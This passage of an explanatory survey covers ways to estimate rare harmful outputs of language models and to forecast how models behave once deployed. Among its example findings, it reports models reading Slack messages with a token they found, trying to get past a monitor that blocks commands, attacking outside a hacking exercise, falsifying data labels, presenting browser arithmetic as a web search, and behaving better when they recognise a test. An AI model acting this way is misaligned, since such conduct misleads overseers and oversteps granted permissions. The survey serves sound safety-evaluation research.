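Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate either. But a reply could reveal the same information in other words, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 replies per query and counted those that contained the key word. They left out topics where one of 100 queries succeeded at least half the time, and they sampled 500 replies per query for topics where fewer than ten queries had succeeded at all. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17. But a probability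 measured this way is either zero or at least 1 in 500, so these forecasts covered a much narrower range than the earlier ones.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times the original number of queries. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has tested a forecast that long. The forecasts are also sensitive to the ten queries that determine the line. They hold only if later queries come from the same source as the test queries, a condition that won't be met when people adapt their requests to a model's refusals.

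### Sampling from a steered copy

A forecast of this kind needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by plain sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to use less. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this for whole replies to a fixed prompt.

They first showed why single replies aren't enough. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, to five downloadable assistants and used another model to judge the replies. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply.

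| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the right-hand column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never led to a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of appearing in that column. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. Measuring rarer behaviour requires a more accurate judge.

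Their proposal is a copy of the model steered towards harmful replies. They take the model's average internal activity on harmful examples, subtract its average activity on harmless ones, and add the difference to the model's activity as it writes, much as other researchers have done with persona vectors. Strong steering produces many harmful replies, but they may be unlike the ones the original model would write. To bring the proposal closer to the original model, they can either mix the two models' probabilities at every token or have the steered copy write only the beginning of the reply and the original model continue it. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give the same token probabilities, so the weight stops changing.

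They chose the steering strength, the mixture and when to switch by trying many combinations on a tenth of the requests. They kept the combination that gave harmful replies the highest average log-probability, weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This favours a proposal that covers the original model's most likely failures.

For each request, they then compared an estimate from 1,000 steered samples with one from 10,000 plain samples. The estimates mostly agreed, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models would flatter users or invent facts in reply to ordinary questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling throughout, with a larger advantage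 for flattery, which was rarer.

This check provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000, because the researchers left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply. Yet some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4. Such an estimate could be far too low if the steered copy rarely produced the most likely kind of harmful reply, as with the poor proposal in the washing-machine example, and the samples would not reveal the error.

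The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the assistants. For the same request to Phi-4, the highest estimate among the paraphrases was 0.0015, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Plain sampling produced harmful replies fairly quickly for paraphrases with high estimates, so at least the upper end of this range is credible. An estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate the risk from a topic. However, the researchers could use estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict fairly accurately the highest estimate among the rest.

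The method requires access to a model's parameters, both to steer the model and to calculate the weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The experiments cover only single replies from models that don't write out reasoning first.

### Methods from statistical physics

Physicists have long used methods for estimating how often a molecule or material enters a state too rare to appear in an ordinary simulation. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to an 8-million-parameter model trained on the simple stories in TinyStories. They asked how often the model would continue the opening of a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability score based on word and sentence length, on which 1 suits a child of five or six and 14 suits a university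 student.

They sample from a tilted distribution, which favours texts x with a high score s(x):

p_t(x) = p(x) × exp(t × s(x)) / Z

The number t sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Reward training leads to the same formula, with the score as the reward and t in place of 1/b. The researchers sample from this distribution without training the model. They cut a finished story at a random point and have the model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher, they keep it. If it scores lower, they keep it only some of the time, and less often the stronger the tilt. After enough steps, the collected stories follow the tilted distribution.

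To recover the original probabilities, they have to undo the tilt, but they don't know Z. So they use a series of tilts, each slightly stronger than the last, and compare the samples where their scores overlap. Suppose that in ordinary samples, texts with a score of 6 are a thousandth as common as texts with a score of 2, and that in tilted samples, after correction, a score of 10 is a thousandth as common as a score of 6. A score of 10 is then a millionth as common as a score of 2, even if no ordinary sample scores 10.

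Dorman and colleagues compared this with about 4.2 million plain samples. Each method generated roughly 400 million tokens. For the hardest texts, plain sampling found few cases or none, while the tilted samples included many and gave much narrower uncertainty ranges. According to the conference's summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generations were enough to study texts with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Plain sampling would need over ten million times as many generations to produce one case on average.

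No one can confirm a figure like that by counting, so Dorman and colleagues looked for signs of problems in their sampling. They discarded runs that had not settled into a stable distribution and repeated the calculation with half of each run. For the rarest texts, some estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially with longer runs.

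Many of the rare texts that were hardest to read were highly repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. This text was nothing like the training stories, but the model gave it a fairly high probability because each repetition made the next more likely, as in the earlier experiments with GPT-2.

The method uses only the generated texts, so it needs less access to the model than Angell and colleagues' does. A researcher could in principle apply it to a commercial model, if the service lets users supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. But the method depends on a score that changes gradually. A story can become harder to read one sentence at a time, and the sampling can use those small changes in the score. If the score is 0 for every harmless reply and 1 for the rare harmful one, it doesn't show which harmless replies are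 closer to the harmful one. Someone would first have to find a substitute score that rises as a reply approaches the harmful behaviour.

Liu and colleagues take such a signal from the model's internal activity. Their method, also adapted from physics, generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to choose which ones to sample more. Suppose it starts with 100 replies to the washing-machine question, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 are polite and two sound irritated. The method then continues 50 copies of the polite beginnings, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and 50 copies of the irritated ones, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the irritated replies end in an insult and none of the polite ones does, the estimated probability of an insult is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

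The method samples all its text from the original model, so researchers don't need to design a proposal. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, with small and large models. If a researcher later changes the definition of an insult, the same samples still give an estimate that is correct on average, whereas a proposal designed for the old definition may miss the new cases.

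A bad grouping still makes individual estimates unreliable. If insults usually followed polite beginnings, half of the beginnings the method continued would still be irritated ones. It would continue fewer polite ones and give each a larger weight. Most estimates would then be too low, and an occasional one would be far too high.

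## Testing models and forecasting what they will do

Most tests of language models are simpler than these methods. A tester runs the model on a set of tasks, scores the results and reports the share that succeeded. That share estimates the probability of success only under the exact conditions of the test.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

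If a model finishes three of ten tries, its true probability of finishing could be far from 30%. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true probability were 6.7%, the chance of finishing three or more of ten tries would be only 2.5%, and if it were 65.2%, the chance of finishing three or fewer would also be 2.5%.

This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 11% to 60%, or a simple Bayesian one. They warn against the most common formula for small tests:

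rate ± 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) / n]

For 3 successes in 10, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58%. If the model had failed all ten times, the formula would give 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain, whereas Clopper–Pearson would give 0% to 31%. In simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

All these intervals cover only repetitions of the same test. The institute directed the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result also depends on the scoring rule. In the same ten attempts, the model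 completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which gives a score of 69% rather than 30%.

The interval doesn't cover a later version of the model either. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. On its own, this is weak evidence of improvement. If nine successes were spread at random over two sets of ten attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

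### What one transcript shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

A transcript like this shows that the model can behave this way in such a setting, but not how often, because OpenAI chose it as an example of bad behaviour. In the simulation that produced the transcript, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks at this severity or higher, or about 1 in 1,600. For the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73, or about 1 in 740. Someone who read one flagged transcript from each model couldn't tell which model misbehaved more often.

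Choosing the transcript at random would help only a little, because if a single random run shows a behaviour, the 95% interval for the behaviour's rate is 2.5% to 100%.

### Repeated answers and related questions

A test with many questions has two sources of chance: which questions the tester happened to include, and which answers the model happened to give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If the tester asks n questions K times each, then

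variance of the average score = [variance between questions + (variance between answers to the same question) / K] / n

If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Asking every question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Unlimited repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

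*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources data noise and prediction noise. Which one matters depends on the claim. The interval for Mythos Preview reflects only prediction noise, because all ten attempts were on one network. A claim about how often the model can take over networks in general would require testing it on a sample of networks.

For the same reason, a tester who asks ten questions 100 times each can't treat the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the error from those averages.

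Questions can also be related to each other. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore uses a clustered standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group

Here s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. If the model tends to get related questions either all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. The table gives Miller's measurements with Anthropic models. The last column is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

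| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

MGSM asks the same 250 problems in ten languages, so it has far fewer independent questions than its size suggests.

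For groups of equal size, *GYROval* (2026) uses a shortcut from survey research that multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their scores. For MGSM, m is 10 and the variance is about 3.5 times larger, so ρ is about 0.28.

The clustered formula needs about 50 groups, according to a rule of thumb in *GYROval*. With only 11 to 20, a significance test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found the formula's intervals unreliable in small tests and prefer a Bayesian model that allows performance to vary between groups.

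Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error in the estimated difference between them, because both usually do badly on the same questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference, by Miller's formula. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three percentage points on programming tasks may be noise. They recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference. That number will vary between tests, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that consistency between runs depends on the model and task difficulty.

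Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise changes the quantity being measured. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the expected score is 67%. At 0, the model is right whenever that probability is above 1/2, so the score is 75%.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

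If the answer is a single token, a tester can read its probability from the next-token distribution and remove prediction noise altogether. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compares three ways of scoring:

| Method | What the software scores | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | the probability of the correct answer | one |
| Multiple choice | whether the correct answer is the most probable option | one per option |
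| Free generation | the text the model writes | one per token |

The methods can disagree even when they all concern the same token. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and on each one the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 and a wrong letter 0.4. Picking the most probable letter gives a score of 100%, while sampling the answers gives about 60%. If the two probabilities were reversed, the scores would be 0% and about 40%. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this mathematically and finds that the smallest possible rate of disagreement depends on how dominant the most probable token is.

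The disagreement can be larger when the model wouldn't normally begin its reply with a letter. Suppose it gives "I" a probability of 0.9, "A" 0.05 and "B" 0.03. Software that compares only the letters' probabilities records A, but the model's usual reply might be "I believe the answer is B". A high probability for "A" can also be misleading, because the model may be about to write a sentence that starts with the article "A". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes both problems. It proposes supplying the opening words of the reply so that a letter naturally comes next. This makes the measurement cleaner, but users don't normally write the beginning of a chatbot's reply.

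Scoring the first token also leaves out any reasoning, which greatly improved accuracy on the difficult science questions described earlier.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) notes that generated answers are noisy and depend heavily on the exact prompt, so it scores an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using both generated answers and log-probabilities. Answers generated under the real sampling settings are a more direct way to forecast what users will see. Log-probabilities are more useful for detecting a small change in a model's preference between fixed options.

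### Questions the model has already seen

A test overestimates a model's ability if its questions and answers were in the training text. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 of 200 questions and can solve half of the others. It gets 40 + 80 = 120 right, a score of 60%, although it would score 50% on new questions. Repeating the test makes the estimate of 60% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

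*Train Once, Answer All* showed that deleting exact copies of the questions from the training text doesn't fully solve this. A tester with access to a model's probabilities could check whether it has memorised a question, as Cooper and colleagues did with books. But the model may have learned the answer from a differently worded discussion of the same problem.

Testers can instead write new questions after training. OpenAI did this to test how Astra behaves when a second model reviews its commands and blocks one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. To test resistance to manipulative prompts, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

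This means Astra can't have memorised the test items, but it may have trained on similar situations. OpenAI says it penalises unauthorised actions during training, so the tests measure how well that training carries over to tasks like these. OpenAI warns that passing them all doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

Many safety tests deliberately use difficult prompts. OpenAI says that Astra's error rates on such prompts aren't representative of ordinary traffic. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that users adapt to a system once it is in use, so even a representative set of prompts can go out of date.

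Researchers at OpenAI tried to forecast rates in real use directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the following procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to judge whether the reply shows any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool.
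4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Since the same judge scores both sets, the comparison shows how realistic the simulation is, not whether the judge is right.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts for three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

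The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates better than assuming that each stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those. But the researchers could identify those categories only afterwards, and choosing them guarantees that the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor.

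The simulation had a clearer advantage over tests with difficult prompts. Of 13 large changes that both methods could forecast, the simulation got the direction right for 12, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

Its largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Users' requests were the same in this comparison, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without it the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

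The rate being forecast also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, it varied more during that time than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The simulation covers only the next reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. It also can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, for which developers would need estimators like those in the previous section.

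Outsiders can't access private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the procedure with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Old chat conversations contain few such tasks.

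Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. For Astra, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own employees and had another model imitate the tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were indistinguishable. The 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol come from this simulation. If the models were equally likely to receive each of the 107 flags, a difference this large would be very unlikely. OpenAI cautions that the figures concern its internal use and don't directly measure safety for outside users.

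### Changed prompts

A small change to the instructions can affect behavior more than a change of model. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Each figure is a good estimate for its own prompt, but someone forecasting real use would have to know how often users forget to state such a limit.

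Rewording a model's context can change its output even when the meaning stays the same. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's compliance with a policy in a standard test didn't carry over reliably when the cues in the context were paraphrased. Part of the drop in compliance came from replies that no longer followed the required format.

### When a model recognises a test

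Tests often look different from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may still ignore that it is a test while working on it. But if a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.05%, a twentieth of the real rate. More runs would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.05%.

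Experiments suggest that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they increased it.

Apollo also tested Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included mentions of being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

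Testing on real conversations reduces this problem, but may not remove it. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The difference between the two therefore isn't explained by awareness that the models wrote down, but this check can't detect unwritten awareness.

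### Forecasts by people and by models

People also forecast models informally, by trying a few questions and deciding what else to trust them with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collecting about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of how people changed their expectations after seeing a model answer a question. The researchers could predict how people generalised, but models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could even do worse on the tasks people chose for it, because its successes led people to trust it too widely. A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier one, but this is less reliably true of a model.

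One could also ask a model to predict its own answer, but the prediction may be wrong. "What would you answer to this question?" is a different context from the question, with its own next-token distribution, and nothing in the pretraining objective guarantees that the two distributions agree. A model that always outputs "heads" when asked to flip a coin might well predict that it would output "heads" half the time.

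Training can improve a model's predictions of its own answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted itself better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model used some information about itself that wasn't in those examples. The advantage appeared on fairly simple tasks but not on more complex ones. A developer would still need to check such forecasts against sampled outputs.

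### Forecasts from training text, samples and internal activity

| Basis of the forecast | What the forecaster needs | What it can predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | the text or its composition, and usually results from other models | average loss, rough test scores, which tasks or answers are harder | can miss effects such as those of insecure code or number sequences |
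| Samples | the finished model, realistic prompts and a way to score replies | rates of behaviours common enough to observe | depends on the prompts and on whether the model recognises the test |
| Internal activity | the model's parameters and a measure linked to the behaviour | which questions will cause problems, or how likely an unseen failure is | depends on the measure, or on assumptions about activity nobody has observed |

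Only the first kind is available before a developer starts training. A model's internal activity can help before fine-tuning, as when Zhang and colleagues used it to predict which test questions would receive misaligned answers. Samples from the finished model are available last, but they require the fewest assumptions about why it behaves as it does.

Researchers also checked these forecasts in different ways. They compared forecasts from training text with test scores, and forecasts from internal activity with answers to test questions or large samples of artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues compared theirs with what the models did in real use.
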